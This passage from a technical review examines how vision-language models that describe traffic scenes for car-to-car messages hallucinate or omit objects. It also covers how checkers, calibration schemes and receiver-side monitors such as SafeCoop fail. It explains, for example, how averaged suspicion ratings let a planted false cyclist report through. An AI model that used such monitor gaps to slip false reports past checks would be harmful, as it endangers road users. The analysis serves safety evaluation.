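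### Making the model look again

Xie, Tonioni and colleagues (2026), in *R-CoV*, check a VLM's description against the image without a separate detector. They did not design the method for traffic. The VLM first describes the image, and a language model lists the objects in the description. For each object, the VLM gives the coordinates of a box around it. The system draws the box on the image in red and asks the VLM seven times to describe what is inside. If none of the answers mentions the object, the language model removes it from the description.

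In one example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported a handbag. When prompted for the handbag's location, it gave a box around somebody's hand, and none of its descriptions of that box mentioned a handbag. The question about the box didn't mention a handbag, so the model was less likely to repeat its mistake than if it had been asked whether there was one.

On photographs of everyday scenes, the check reduced the share of captions with at least one invented object from 52 to 30 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and from 42 to 30 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. A combined measure of accuracy and completeness rose slightly for both models, so the check did not work only by removing detail from the captions. All the published percentages for this test are even whole numbers, which suggests that it used only 50 images. If so, the improvement for Qwen2.5-VL is six captions.

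The check's accuracy depends a good deal on its settings. One mention in seven is enough to keep an object. When Xie and colleagues required at least three, accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 91.6 per cent to 87.0, the same as with no check, because the model began to reject real objects. Showing the model only the area inside the box reduced accuracy to 83.9 per cent, apparently because this removed the surroundings.

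This last result may not hold for newer models. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026), models had to click on a particular item in a screenshot. A second attempt on an enlarged part of the screenshot reduced misses by 65 per cent for Gemini 3.8 and 41 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1, which missed less often to begin with, showed no clear improvement. Enlarging may well help with a distant cyclist who covers only a few pixels, but nobody seems to have tested this on road images.

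R-CoV starts from the objects in the description, so it can't find an omitted cyclist. Its tests on captions only measured whether the objects mentioned existed, so its effect on wrong descriptions of real objects is unknown. It also needed about 13 seconds per question to beat the unchecked model. That delay may be acceptable for a roadside unit reporting a broken-down lorry, but not for a car reporting a moving cyclist.

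### Writing from a list instead of an image

A sender could also use a detector to list objects with their positions and speeds, and have the language model turn that list, rather than an image, into sentences. This makes checking much easier, because software can compare every object and number in the text with the list. It can catch a fabrication or misdescription by the language model, and it can add a listed cyclist whom the model left out.

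But the check can't find errors in the list itself. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian, the message will report a pedestrian, and if it misses a cyclist, the message will omit the cyclist. Tests that provide a perfect list therefore make the approach look safer than it is. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) makes this point about a driving benchmark that gave models the locations of the objects. A real car would have to find the objects itself, and performance drops significantly without exact locations.

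*Exploring LLM in Semantic Communication for V2X Networks* (2026) describes a system that works from structured data. Five simulated cars sent short natural-language summaries of their surroundings to a server, where GPT-4o chose the cars' next moves. The summaries took 33.5 per cent less data than the structured text they replaced. That text was in a wordy format, so the saving probably wouldn't apply to compact V2X messages. The experiment measured how much data the summaries used but didn't check whether they were true.

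This approach also loses much of the benefit of free text. If the list has no entry for "unsteady", the message can't safely describe a cyclist as unsteady. If the list contains only types, positions and speeds, a Collective Perception Message can carry the same content with a confidence level and no sentences to misread. As a compromise, the message could take its facts from the detector and include a comment from the VLM, marked as unconfirmed.

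### Three checkers that miss the same cyclist

Checks that use several models or several captions are most valuable when the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one checker doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Suppose three checkers each overlook a cyclist in 10 per cent of images. If their errors are independent, all three overlook the cyclist in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

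or 0.1 per cent of images. If they all fail on the same images, the figure is 10 per cent, and the second and third checkers add nothing.

In practice the errors probably fall somewhere in between. For example, there may be 5 per cent of images, such as those with low sun, in which every checker fails. To reach 10 per cent overall, each must also fail on about 5.3 per cent of the remaining images, here independently of the others. The chance of losing the cyclist also depends on how many checkers must report the cyclist for the message to include them:

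| The message includes the cyclist if | Omitted, independent errors | Omitted, partly shared errors | Omitted, fully shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one checker reports them | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| At least two report them | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| All three report them | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |

Joint failure is 50 times as common with partly shared errors as with independent ones. The last row shows that if the sender demands full agreement, three good checkers can omit a cyclist more often than one would alone, because any of them can block the message. The first rule avoids this but lets through every fabrication. If each checker invented a cyclist in 10 per cent of empty scenes, independently of the others, at least one would do so in 27.1 per cent of them.

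Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, measured how far the errors of 17 VLMs overlap on general questions about images. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family, such as two versions of Qwen, and 0.53 between families. Zero would mean no relation and 1 would mean that they fail on exactly the same questions. If two checkers each have a miss rate *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, then

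share of cyclists missed by both = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each checker misses 10 per cent of cyclists (*p* = 0.1), two independent checkers would both miss 1 per cent. With Bugaud's average correlations, they would both miss 5.8 per cent if they came from different model families and 7.0 per cent if they came from the same one. The two higher figures assume that the correlations also hold for cyclists in traffic, which nobody has shown. By another measure in the same study, the 17 models were only about as diverse as three independent ones.

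Such overlap lets a majority overrule a model that is right. On about 2 per cent of questions in the largest of Bugaud's three sets, the best single model was right and the weighted vote was wrong. The vote corrected the best model on about another 2 per cent, so all 17 models voting together scored 86.7 per cent, compared with 86.3 for the best one alone. Five of the 17 were versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which could outvote models from smaller families when they shared a mistake. Giving each family one vote corrected the answers to about a quarter of the questions on which the majority had been wrong and the best model right, but it reduced accuracy on easier questions.

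The same thing could happen with a partly hidden cyclist. Suppose one model, trained on high-resolution images, detects a wheel behind a parked van, while two others detect only the van. A majority vote deletes the cyclist from the message. The vote fails because the best evidence came from a minority, which is most likely with hard images.

Bad lighting is one possible cause of shared errors on the road. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) added artificial glare to driving images. Four of the five models became 5 to 13 points less accurate on questions about objects, numbers and directions. Glare made little difference on another set of questions, which relied more on knowledge of driving rules. The results show that one condition can weaken several checkers at once, but not whether the models failed on the same images.

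*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Six VLMs answered questions about general images before and after Zhang blurred the part of each image relevant to the question. For each question, Zhang measured how much the blur changed the model's answer probabilities. The blur tended to have little effect on the same questions across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, and the correlation was only slightly weaker between models from different families. In some examples, three models all wrongly answered that a visible object was absent, each with over 99 per cent confidence, so a sender that checked for agreement or high confidence would not have caught the error.

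The results for newer models are mixed. In the screenshot test by Shi and colleagues, comparing GPT-6.1's clicks with its own second attempt caught 17 per cent of the wrong ones. Comparing them with a different model's clicks caught 61 per cent, but also raised more false alarms. This is fairly good evidence for choosing a checker from another company, and it casts doubt on self-checks like the one in BetterCheck.

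Omissions overlapped much more. Shi and colleagues also asked models to list all the objects in crowded pictures, then looked at those GPT-6.1 had missed three times in a row. On shop shelves, aerial photographs and pictures of many similar objects, another model found only 0.7 to 9 per cent of these missed objects in one attempt. On a separate sample of the aerial photographs, Sonnet 5.5 found 68 per cent of all objects. If its misses had been unrelated to GPT-6.1's, it should have found a similar share of the objects GPT-6.1 missed. Street scenes may be easier because the objects in these pictures can be tiny, although a distant cyclist can also look tiny.

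A checker that uses a different kind of sensor may share fewer causes of error with the model. Low sun can cause errors in every model that uses the same camera image, but it doesn't affect radar. A van could still hide a cyclist from all the sensors on one car, which is a reason to compare reports from different vehicles.

### When to delete an unconfirmed statement

If a check fails to confirm a statement, the sender has to decide whether to delete it. Shi and colleagues show that, when an omission and a fabrication are equally bad, deletion reduces the total error only if fewer than half of the deleted statements are correct. In their tests, deletion helped on shop shelves, where models listed too many objects, and usually hurt on the pictures of many similar objects, where models listed too few.

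For traffic, the two errors may have very different costs. Deletion is then worthwhile if

chance that the statement is true < cost of a fabrication / (cost of a fabrication + cost of an omission)

If omitting a cyclist is nine times as harmful as inventing one, the sender should delete a statement reporting a cyclist only if it is less than 10 per cent likely to be true. BetterCheck's deletions would be far above that limit, since about 98 per cent of the sentences that GPT-4o discarded were true, as were about 73 per cent of those that LLaVA discarded.

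At a motorway camera, by contrast, incidents are so rare that perhaps only 1 per cent of the warnings from Tong and colleagues' system would be true even before a check. A warning that failed a reasonable check would be even less likely to be true, so deleting it would usually be right. The same check could therefore make sense for motorway crash warnings but be dangerous for reports of cyclists in a city. In the city, the sender could instead send a doubtful report with a low confidence attached, provided that confidence is accurate.

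## Can a message state how likely it is to be wrong?

If each report of a cyclist came with a probability that it was true, the receiving car could ease off the accelerator for a doubtful report and brake for a near-certain one. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 80 per cent of reports sent with a probability of 0.8 turn out to be true.

A message's confidence score has to be calibrated, and it also has to be higher when the report is true. A detector that is right half the time and attaches 0.5 to every report is perfectly calibrated, but a receiver can't use its scores to tell true reports from false ones.

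UNCAP, a system from October 2025, is the most developed attempt to include error probabilities in messages between cars that plan with a VLM. Its mathematics is based on conformal prediction, a general method for turning a model's raw confidence into a bound on its error rate.

### From held-out examples to a threshold

Conformal prediction needs labelled examples that the model was not trained on. Suppose there are 19 of them, each a detected road user whose true type is known.

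1. Run the detector on them and give each a miss score, which is 1 minus the confidence that the detector gave to the true type. If it gave "cyclist" 0.7 for a real cyclist, the score is 0.3.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, such as 10 per cent.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and read off the threshold. With *n* examples and error rate *α*, it is the score in place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is the 18th of the 19 scores. Suppose it is 0.7.
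4. For a new road user, keep every type whose miss score would be no higher than the threshold, which here means a confidence of at least 0.3. If the detector gives cyclist 0.55, pedestrian 0.35 and motorcyclist 0.10, the answer is "cyclist or pedestrian".

The new road user's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls in the first 18 places at least 90 per cent of the time, and in those cases the answer includes the true type. This holds for any detector, but a poor one will often produce long lists of types.

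The guarantee holds only if new scenes come from the same mix as the held-out ones, so a threshold set on dry summer days carries no guarantee in snow. It also applies only on average. If an eighth of road users are cyclists, a system can reach 90 per cent overall by being right for 99 per cent of the others and 30 per cent of the cyclists.

Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested the method in the CARLA simulator. They drew a car's planned path on its camera image and asked a VLM whether following it would be safe. The aim was to flag 90 per cent of the paths that led to a collision within 2.5 seconds. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

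| Method | Colliding paths flagged, % | Safe paths flagged, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The VLM's own verdict | 4.6 | 0.3 |
| Calibrated, with one correction for both outcomes | 70.9 | 15.4 |
| Calibrated, with a separate fixed threshold for each outcome | 77.5 | 27.7 |
| Full method, with separate thresholds adapted to similar scenes | 89.6 | 51.8 |
| Full method, but using the VLM's own probabilities | 99.2 | 95.6 |

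The test scenarios did not appear in the calibration set, so the assumption did not strictly hold, and the simpler versions missed the target. The full method nearly reached it but flagged half of the safe paths. About one in four alarms was true, even though these scenarios were designed to be dangerous.

In the middle three rows, the scores came from a small classifier trained on the VLM's internal state. With the VLM's own probabilities, the monitor had to flag almost everything to catch the collisions. Calibration can set a threshold for a score, but it can't add information the score lacks.

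### How UNCAP exchanges reports

UNCAP has five steps:

1. Every connected car broadcasts its position and heading.
2. The receiving car selects the cars whose reports could affect its next manoeuvre, using a safety distance of 50 metres, and asks only those.
3. The selected cars reply with the objects they have detected. Each object has a confidence from YOLOv9, an ordinary object detector.
4. The receiving car merges these reports with its own detections. If both cars report the same object, it keeps the higher of the two confidences.
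5. Software describes the merged objects in sentences, and GPT-4o uses them to choose an action, such as merging or waiting.

One sample sentence describes a hidden vehicle 6.4 metres away, facing north and moving fast, with "perception confidence 0.76". The 0.76 is the detector's confidence in its classification of the object, and doesn't cover the distance, the speed or anything a VLM might add in its own words. A Collective Perception Message could carry most of the same content, as with other messages written from a list of detections.

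The samples also suggest that the test avoided some of the hardest problems. A helper car reports another vehicle's speed and three-dimensional size to more than ten decimal places, a precision that a camera detector can't achieve, so these values presumably came from the simulator's records. Both cars also refer to the vehicle by the same number, so the receiver knows which reports concern the same object. On a real road, the receiver would have to match the reports using imprecise positions.

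### Which part earned the gain?

UNCAP compares five versions on four simulated scenarios, including motorway merging and junctions with hidden vehicles. The plain-text version stands in for Gao and colleagues' LangCoop design.

| What the cars exchanged | Driving score, % | Route completed, % | Infraction factor, % | Data, KB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 48.9 | 39.7 | 62 | – |
| Plain text, no merging | 52.4 | 79.6 | 65 | 89 |
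| Text with confidence-based merging | 78.8 | 87.2 | 90 | 89 |
| The same, from selected cars only (full UNCAP) | 80.3 | 89.2 | 90 | 33 |
| Full UNCAP plus images | 69.5 | 88.3 | 78 | 33,600 |

Merging accounted for 26.4 of the 31.4 points gained. Selection added only 1.5 points but cut the data by 63 per cent. On a larger set of nine scenarios, full UNCAP scored 84.2.

In the first row, a driving score of 48.9 is inconsistent with a route completion of 39.7 per cent. The usual driving score can't exceed the share of the route completed, because the infraction factor (100 per cent means no violations) can only lower it. The other rows fit this formula closely. A completion of about 79 per cent would fit the first row, so the 39.7 may be a misprint. If so, plain messages hardly helped the cars get further, and most of the full system's benefit came from fewer violations.

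It is also unclear whether the confidence figures caused the gain from merging. The plain-text version lacked both the merged object list and the confidences, and no version merged the reports with the same confidence for every object. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (2026) shows why that comparison matters. In a different driving simulator, adding a VLM's frame-by-frame safety score reduced the catastrophe rate from 28.1 to 19.2 per cent. Replacing the score with a constant gave 17.6 per cent, and replaying scores from an unrelated drive gave 21.0, so the benefit evidently didn't depend on the score matching the scene.

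UNCAP also reports that messages raised the average confidence in detected objects from 0.25 to 0.71. But its rule for combining confidences always keeps the higher one, so the average couldn't fall, and the increase isn't evidence that the cars identified more objects correctly. The 61 per cent reduction in "decision uncertainty" has a similar weakness, because it measures the probability GPT-4o gave its own plan. In one example, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.993 to not merging when it had received no descriptions of other cars. Its prompt told it not to merge in that situation, so the figure shows how clearly the instruction applied rather than how safe the decision was.

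### A phantom cyclist at 0.9

UNCAP values each report about an object by how much it raises the receiver's confidence:

merged confidence = the higher of the receiver's and the sender's

value of the report = log(merged confidence / receiver's own confidence)

The designers treat a value of zero or less as a sign that a report is uninformative or harmful. However, the merged confidence is never below the receiver's own, so the value can be zero but never negative, and it can't mark any report about an object as harmful.

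Suppose the sender reports a cyclist who isn't there with confidence 0.9, and the receiver's own detector gives the same cyclist 0.1. The receiver keeps the false cyclist at 0.9 and values the report at log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.2. If its own detector had given 0.6, the value would have been 0.4. A report therefore appears more valuable when the receiver's own evidence contradicts it more strongly.

One could reply that calibration prevents this, since a calibrated sender gives 0.9 only to reports that are true nine times out of ten. But that rate is an average over all such reports, and it no longer holds once the receiver has evidence of its own. Imagine two cars looking at places where a cyclist is present half the time. Each car is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the other, and gives a confidence of 0.9 if it detects a cyclist and 0.1 if it doesn't. Both cars are then perfectly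 calibrated, but the merged figure isn't:

| Cars that detect a cyclist | Merged confidence | Cyclist really there, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.9 | 98.8 |
| Only one | 0.9 | 50 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Merging treats the first two rows the same, although a detection should be nearly certain when the cars agree and remain in doubt when they disagree. The report is worth 2.2 if only the sender detects the cyclist but nothing if both cars do, even though it then makes the receiver's own detection much more reliable. The problem grows with the number of cars. Overall, detections with a merged confidence of 0.9 are correct 84 per cent of the time with two cars and 71 per cent with five, because each extra car can add false detections that the others can't overrule.

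UNCAP's rule makes sense when something blocks the receiver's view, which is the case it was designed for. If a van hides the place where the cyclist would be, the receiver's 0.1 is no evidence against the sender's 0.9, and averaging the two could make the receiver miss a real cyclist. But a clear view of an empty road can also produce 0.1, and then the receiver's score should count. To tell these cases apart, the receiver would have to work out which areas its sensors cover.

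UNCAP's calibrated bound concerns the chance of classifying a detected object correctly, such as calling a cyclist a cyclist rather than a pedestrian. It doesn't cover phantom detections, where there is no object and so no correct type, unless the calibration set includes phantoms marked as false. It also doesn't cover a cyclist the detector missed, because the message then has no entry that could carry a confidence.

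UNCAP also values each message by how much it raises GPT-4o's probability for the receiver's plan, and the receiver excludes messages that don't raise it. Taken literally, this rule could exclude the most important warnings. If GPT-4o gives merging a probability of 0.9, and a true report of a fast car in the next lane lowers it to 0.2, the report's value is log(0.2 / 0.9) = −1.5, so the receiver discards it. If the comparison instead allows the plan to change, a report of a nonexistent obstacle that makes GPT-4o certain it should stop gets a positive value.

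### Does the formula match its own bound?

UNCAP's calculation of uncertainty departs from standard conformal prediction in two ways. The first may only be a notation error. The share of held-out miss scores below the threshold estimates how often the answer is right, and the error rate is 1 minus that share. UNCAP defines the error rate this way but then uses the share itself as the "uncertainty", which would give the most reliable detections the highest uncertainty. The sample messages correctly pair a confidence of 0.76 with an uncertainty of 0.24, so the software may not contain the mistake.

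The second is more serious. Standard conformal prediction fixes the error rate first and accepts however many types the threshold lets through. UNCAP needs exactly one type per object, so it waits until the detector has produced its answer and then sets the threshold at the miss score of the second most likely type. Only types that score below the threshold count, which leaves just the most likely one:

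threshold = 1 − second-highest confidence

It then takes the error rate from the held-out scores. But *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (2023) explains that the guarantee no longer holds if the error rate depends on the data.

A hypothetical detector shows how far off the result can be. It chooses between cyclist and pedestrian, and its top confidence is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, but it is right only 60 per cent of the time, whatever its confidence. Suppose it reports a cyclist with 0.95 confidence, which leaves 0.05 for pedestrian and gives a threshold of 0.95. The held-out examples it got right all have miss scores of 0.2 or less, well below the threshold. For those it got wrong, the miss score equals the top confidence, so three quarters of them also fall below 0.95. The formula therefore gives a 60 + ¾ × 40 = 90 per cent chance that the report is right, when the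 true figure is 60 per cent.

The threshold also depends on the top confidence only through what it leaves for the other types. A detector with 12 types might give "cyclist" 0.34 and each of the others 0.06, which produces a threshold of 0.94. A clearer detection, with 0.9 for cyclist and 0.1 for pedestrian, produces a threshold of 0.9. The vaguer detection can therefore get the higher calibrated confidence.

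Two sound methods give a single answer with an error estimate. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) fixes the number of types in advance and lets the error rate vary. It compares the new score with the average of the held-out scores instead of ranking it among them. Its guarantee is weaker because it bounds the error rate only approximately, and only by the average of the rates the method chooses. A simpler option is to group held-out detections, including false ones, by their top confidence and count how many in each group are correct. Both methods require new scenes to resemble the held-out ones.

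### Can the VLM supply the number itself?

A detector does not give a confidence score for a statement like "the cyclist appears unsteady". That score would have to come from the VLM, either as a number it writes or from the probabilities it assigns to its words. The evidence on both methods is mostly discouraging, although it comes from small open models and recorded images.

The closest evidence on driving comes from Mammen and colleagues, who measured calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for five models of up to 10 billion parameters. They don't specify whether the models stated their confidence in words. On questions about objects, numbers and directions in clear images, the gap ranged from 19 percentage points for Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 to 55 for Gemma4-E4B. Qwen3.5-9B was right 42 per cent of the time, with a gap of 50 points. If its confidence was consistently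 too high, it averaged about 92 per cent. Artificial glare cut its accuracy to 30 per cent, but on the same assumption its average confidence was still about 93 per cent.

On questions from French driving-theory tests, the gaps were smaller, at 14 to 24 points. But an uncertainty score designed to take account of the image barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer picked at random, the score ranked them correctly 49 to 57 per cent of the time across the five models, compared with 50 per cent by chance. DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving, had the smallest gap but also the lowest ranking rate, at 49 per cent. Its confidence was fairly reasonable on average but didn't help show whether a particular answer was right.

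In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) added simulated fog to 1,000 outdoor photographs and tested whether five models of 2 to 5 billion parameters could identify a marked object from four options. In the densest fog, with visibility of about 2 metres, all five were close to guessing. Four gave a readable confidence, and their average confidence was still 61 to 100 per cent. Instructing two of them to give a low number if the image was unclear didn't help, and their confidence was 90 and 96 per cent. Accuracy stayed high until visibility fell to about 60 metres, so this is a failure in extreme fog. However, the marked objects were fairly large, and a distant cyclist would disappear in thinner fog.

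Giving the models an explicit option not to answer worked better. When the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", four of the five models chose it for 85 to 97 per cent of questions at a visibility of 8 metres. When the option read only "I don't know", one of those four chose it just 53 per cent of the time. The fifth model chose the longer option even for 96 per cent of the clear images. The option also failed on yes/no questions, where the same four models used it at most 10 per cent of the time. In the densest fog, three of the four answered "no" to nearly every question about whether the marked object was of a given type, even when it was. Two of those three stated an average confidence of 100 per cent. A sender that asked "Is that a cyclist?" in such fog could therefore leave a cyclist out of its message while reporting full confidence.

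Models also seem poor at recognizing which scenes are likely to mislead them. For *BD-HazardVLM* (2026), people marked about 65 per cent of a set of Bangladeshi road images as likely to cause hallucinations. Three small VLMs flagged at most 0.3 per cent of those images. The second figure measures how often the models gave a warning, not how often they hallucinated.

Training a model to state better numbers may not solve the problem, because the numbers can match its average accuracy better while still depending little on what it has just written about the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of Qwen3-VL-8B's written reasoning and measured how much its stated confidence changed. The model's confidence in what it had perceived hardly changed in 64 to 73 per cent of cases before calibration training, and in 70 to 79 per cent afterwards.

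No comparable test of the leading late-2026 models on traffic scenes seems to exist. Kelly and colleagues found in their exam that such models often gave wrong answers without expressing doubt, but they didn't ask the models for probabilities. Some commercial models also don't provide the probabilities of their words, so UNCAP couldn't calculate GPT-5's confidence in its plans.

A sender can still apply conformal prediction to any number it can obtain, such as a stated confidence or the share of repeated answers that agree, but the number has to vary with the evidence. On a general image test in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average word-level confidence of 99.9 per cent but was right 55.6 per cent of the time. All 2,000 answers fell in the top confidence band, so a rule to send only statements above 90 per cent would have let every mistake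 through.

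## What does a false message do to the receiving car, and can that car check it?

If a false statement gets past the sender's checks, only the receiving car can stop it from affecting how that car drives. The receiver usually doesn't have the image the text describes, but it can compare the text with its own camera images, messages from other vehicles and what the same sender reported a moment earlier.

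Gao and colleagues tried all three comparisons in SafeCoop, which appears to be the only published experiment on how false sentences change the driving of the cars that receive them. It used 32 critical scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with four connected cars that exchanged text as in LangCoop. GPT-4.1-mini drove the cars and GPT-4.1 ran the checks. The researchers planted the false content, so the results show how much harm it can do, but not how often a VLM would write it.

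### Worse than silence, but not for pedestrians

| What the cars received | Driving score | Route completed, % | Pedestrian collisions per km | Vehicle collisions per km |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound messages | 55.9 | 72.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| No messages | 34.7 | 55.7 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Messages partly or wholly lost | 39.6 | 58.0 | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Out-of-date messages | 42.3 | 58.1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
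| False content, no checks | 30.3 | 42.6 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| False content, with checks | 51.3 | 62.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

Cars that received false content scored 4.4 points lower than cars that received nothing, mainly because they completed less of their routes. Per kilometre, they hit fewer pedestrians and about half as many vehicles. This may be because they often slowed or stopped for hazards that weren't there, which leaves routes unfinished but makes collisions less likely. The results can't confirm this because they combine the effects of planted fabrications, omissions and misdescriptions.

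The experiment comes closest to testing omissions separately in the row for lost messages, where the researchers randomly dropped parts of messages and sometimes whole messages. These cars had more collisions per kilometre than cars that received no messages, although their driving score was higher. A car may drive as if an incomplete description were complete. The published figures have no error ranges, so part of the difference could be chance.

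The out-of-date messages resemble what an accurate but slow VLM would send. They led to a higher driving score than sending no messages, but one about 14 points lower than current messages did.

In another experiment, Gao and colleagues replaced the other cars' messages with 4,096 meaningless characters, and the driving score rose from 34.7 to 40.0. They think the longer input let the model do more computation before choosing an action. If so, about a quarter of the 21-point gain from sound messages may have come from their length rather than their content. The false messages would also look more harmful, since the score with them was nearly 10 points lower than with the meaningless text. But 1,024 meaningless characters raised the score by only half a point, so the larger gain may be partly noise.

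### Checking the text, the camera and the other cars

Each of SafeCoop's three checks rates a message from 1 to 5. The paper calls the ratings trust scores, although a higher rating means more suspicion.

The text check uses a language model to pick out the parts of the message that could be harmful or malicious, rates each one, and takes the highest rating as its result. It uses no sensor data.

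The camera check first converts the positions in the message to the receiver's point of view. A VLM then compares the description with the image from the receiver's front camera and looks for invented objects, missing objects and wrong details. Its instructions limit the comparison to the area that both cars can see. Again, the check uses the highest rating.

The consensus check averages three ratings: how much a message disagrees with most of the other vehicles, how much it conflicts with the receiver's own description, and how abruptly it changes from the sender's previous messages.

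The receiver then averages the three checks:

suspicion = (text rating + camera rating + consensus rating) / 3

If the result is above 2.5, the receiver discards the sender's whole message, so a false sentence about a parked car can make it discard a true sentence about a cyclist.

The checks raised the driving score under false content from 30.3 to 51.3, recovering about 82 per cent of the loss. Most of this gain probably came from the text check. When Gao and colleagues added the checks one at a time, in a version of the test that also included fake senders, the score rose from 35.1 with no checks to 49.3 with the text check alone, 51.8 with the camera check added and 52.6 with all three.

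This is less encouraging for catching honest mistakes than it looks. A text check can recognise a message that tells a car to do something dangerous, but it cannot show whether a cyclist mentioned in a message exists. The out-of-date messages are probably a better guide to honest mistakes, because they were once true and read normally. With those messages, the score was 42.3 without any checks, 41.0 with the text check alone, and only 46.3 with all three checks together.

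The researchers also reported no run with the checks on and only true messages. On a real road most senders would be honest, so it matters how often the checks would discard true messages.

### Why one full alarm can't reject a message

Suppose a message reports a cyclist where the receiver's front camera clearly shows an empty road. The text check gives 1 because the text reads normally, the camera check gives 5, and the consensus check gives 1 if it finds nothing wrong. The average is 7 / 3 = 2.33, which is below 2.5, so the receiver keeps the message. The three ratings must total more than 7.5 for a rejection, and a single check can contribute at most 5.

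In practice, the consensus check may help, because one of its three parts compares the message with the receiver's own description. If that part also gives 5 and the other two give 1, the consensus rating is 2.33 and the receiver discards the message. But this doesn't help if the invented cyclist is supposedly behind a van:

| Evidence against the cyclist | Text | Camera | Consensus | Average | Result |
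| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Receiver's camera only | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2.33 | Kept |
| Receiver's camera and its own description | 1 | 5 | 2.33 | 2.78 | Discarded |
| Every part of the consensus check, but hidden from the camera | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.33 | Kept |

In the last row, the receiver keeps the false report even though the consensus check gives it the highest possible suspicion rating. Using the highest of the three ratings instead of the average would fix this, but then an error in any one check could make the receiver discard a true report of a cyclist.

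### Accuracy and delay

Gao and colleagues ran the checks with six models and measured how well each identified the false senders. Their measure, the F1 score, combines precision, which is the share of rejected senders that really were false, with recall, which is the share of false senders that the receiver rejected:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test combined false content with fake senders. The last column gives the distance a car travels at 50 kilometres an hour while it waits for the result.

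| Model running the checks | F1, % | Delay, seconds | Distance travelled, m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.9 | 1.01 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.5 | 0.73 | 10 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.4 | 2.81 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3 | 0.98 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.5 | 3.10 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7 | 0.74 | 10 |

A receiver would have an F1 score of 75 per cent, for example, if it rejected three quarters of the false senders and a quarter of the senders it rejected were honest. The two smallest models were nearly useless. Of the others, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate and almost the fastest, so accuracy did not require a long delay. All six models now have successors, which would probably do better.

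None of the models met the real-time requirement, which the researchers put at 20 to 500 milliseconds. The driving scores don't reflect this delay because the simulator paused until every model had answered. On a road, the delay would add to the second or more that the sender's VLM takes to write the message.

### Confirming what the receiver can't see

A message is most useful when it reports something the receiver can't see, but then the receiver's cameras can't confirm it. In the system described by Wang, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) in *ITS Fairy*, a roadside server collects the object lists that vehicles send. It then tells each car only about objects that the car has not reported itself and that are on course to pass within 5 metres of it in the next 10 seconds.

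Wang and colleagues simulated pairs of cars approaching a lane merge with a building between them. For each encounter, they recorded the shortest time to closest approach that the car's software calculated, which shows how much time was left to react. Without messages from a server, the median was at most 0.08 seconds at speeds from 40 to 120 kilometres an hour. With them, it was between 3.8 and 9.5 seconds. The server sent structured messages, not VLM descriptions. But it selects objects because the receiver has not reported them, so the receiver could not confirm any of them against its own detections.

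Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, give the mathematical reason. Their system divides the road into small squares and updates the probability that something occupies each one. For a cyclist, the same rule can be written as

odds after looking = odds before × (chance of detecting nothing if the cyclist is there / chance of detecting nothing if nobody is there)

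If a van blocks the view, the two chances are equal, so the odds don't change. Suppose a trustworthy sender's report makes a cyclist 90 per cent likely, and the receiver's detector then finds nothing. If it also correctly finds nothing in 90 per cent of empty places, the result depends on the view:

| Receiver's view of the place | Cyclists there that the detector would miss, % | Chance that the cyclist is real, % |
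| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 10 | 50 |
| Partly blocked | 50 | 83 |
| Fully blocked | 90 | 90 |

SafeCoop's camera check uses only the front image, so it also couldn't assess a report about a vehicle behind the car, even if nothing blocked the view. In a recorded example from Yang and colleagues, a vehicle is 37.8 metres behind the car and moving in the same direction at about 14 metres a second, and the car might not detect it without the roadside camera. Reports about objects the car might not detect itself would be common, since 44 per cent of the labelled objects in those recordings matched only the roadside camera's labels.

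A receiver can still test some claims about places it can't see. Antonopoulos and colleagues propose checking whether the sender could have seen the object from the position it reported for itself. If a wall stands between them, either the object's position or the sender's must be wrong. They also propose looking for contradictions where two vehicles' views overlap. Their experiment measured how much of a roundabout the cars could cover and how accurately they mapped it, but did not measure how many false reports these tests would catch. The receiver also needs to know which area each sender covered. A Collective Perception Message includes that information, but a paragraph of text normally doesn't.

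In *TruPercept* (2019), a simulated pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked truck, hidden from the receiving car but visible to an oncoming one. The oncoming car reported the pedestrian and also a nonexistent object in the receiving car's path, less than 10 metres ahead. Scoring the reports by trust lowered the false object's score but did not remove the object. An additional plausibility check removed it and kept the pedestrian. But the false object was in a place that the receiving car's sensors could presumably cover. If it had also been behind the truck, the receiving car could not have used its own sensors to tell it from the pedestrian.

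### Asking other vehicles

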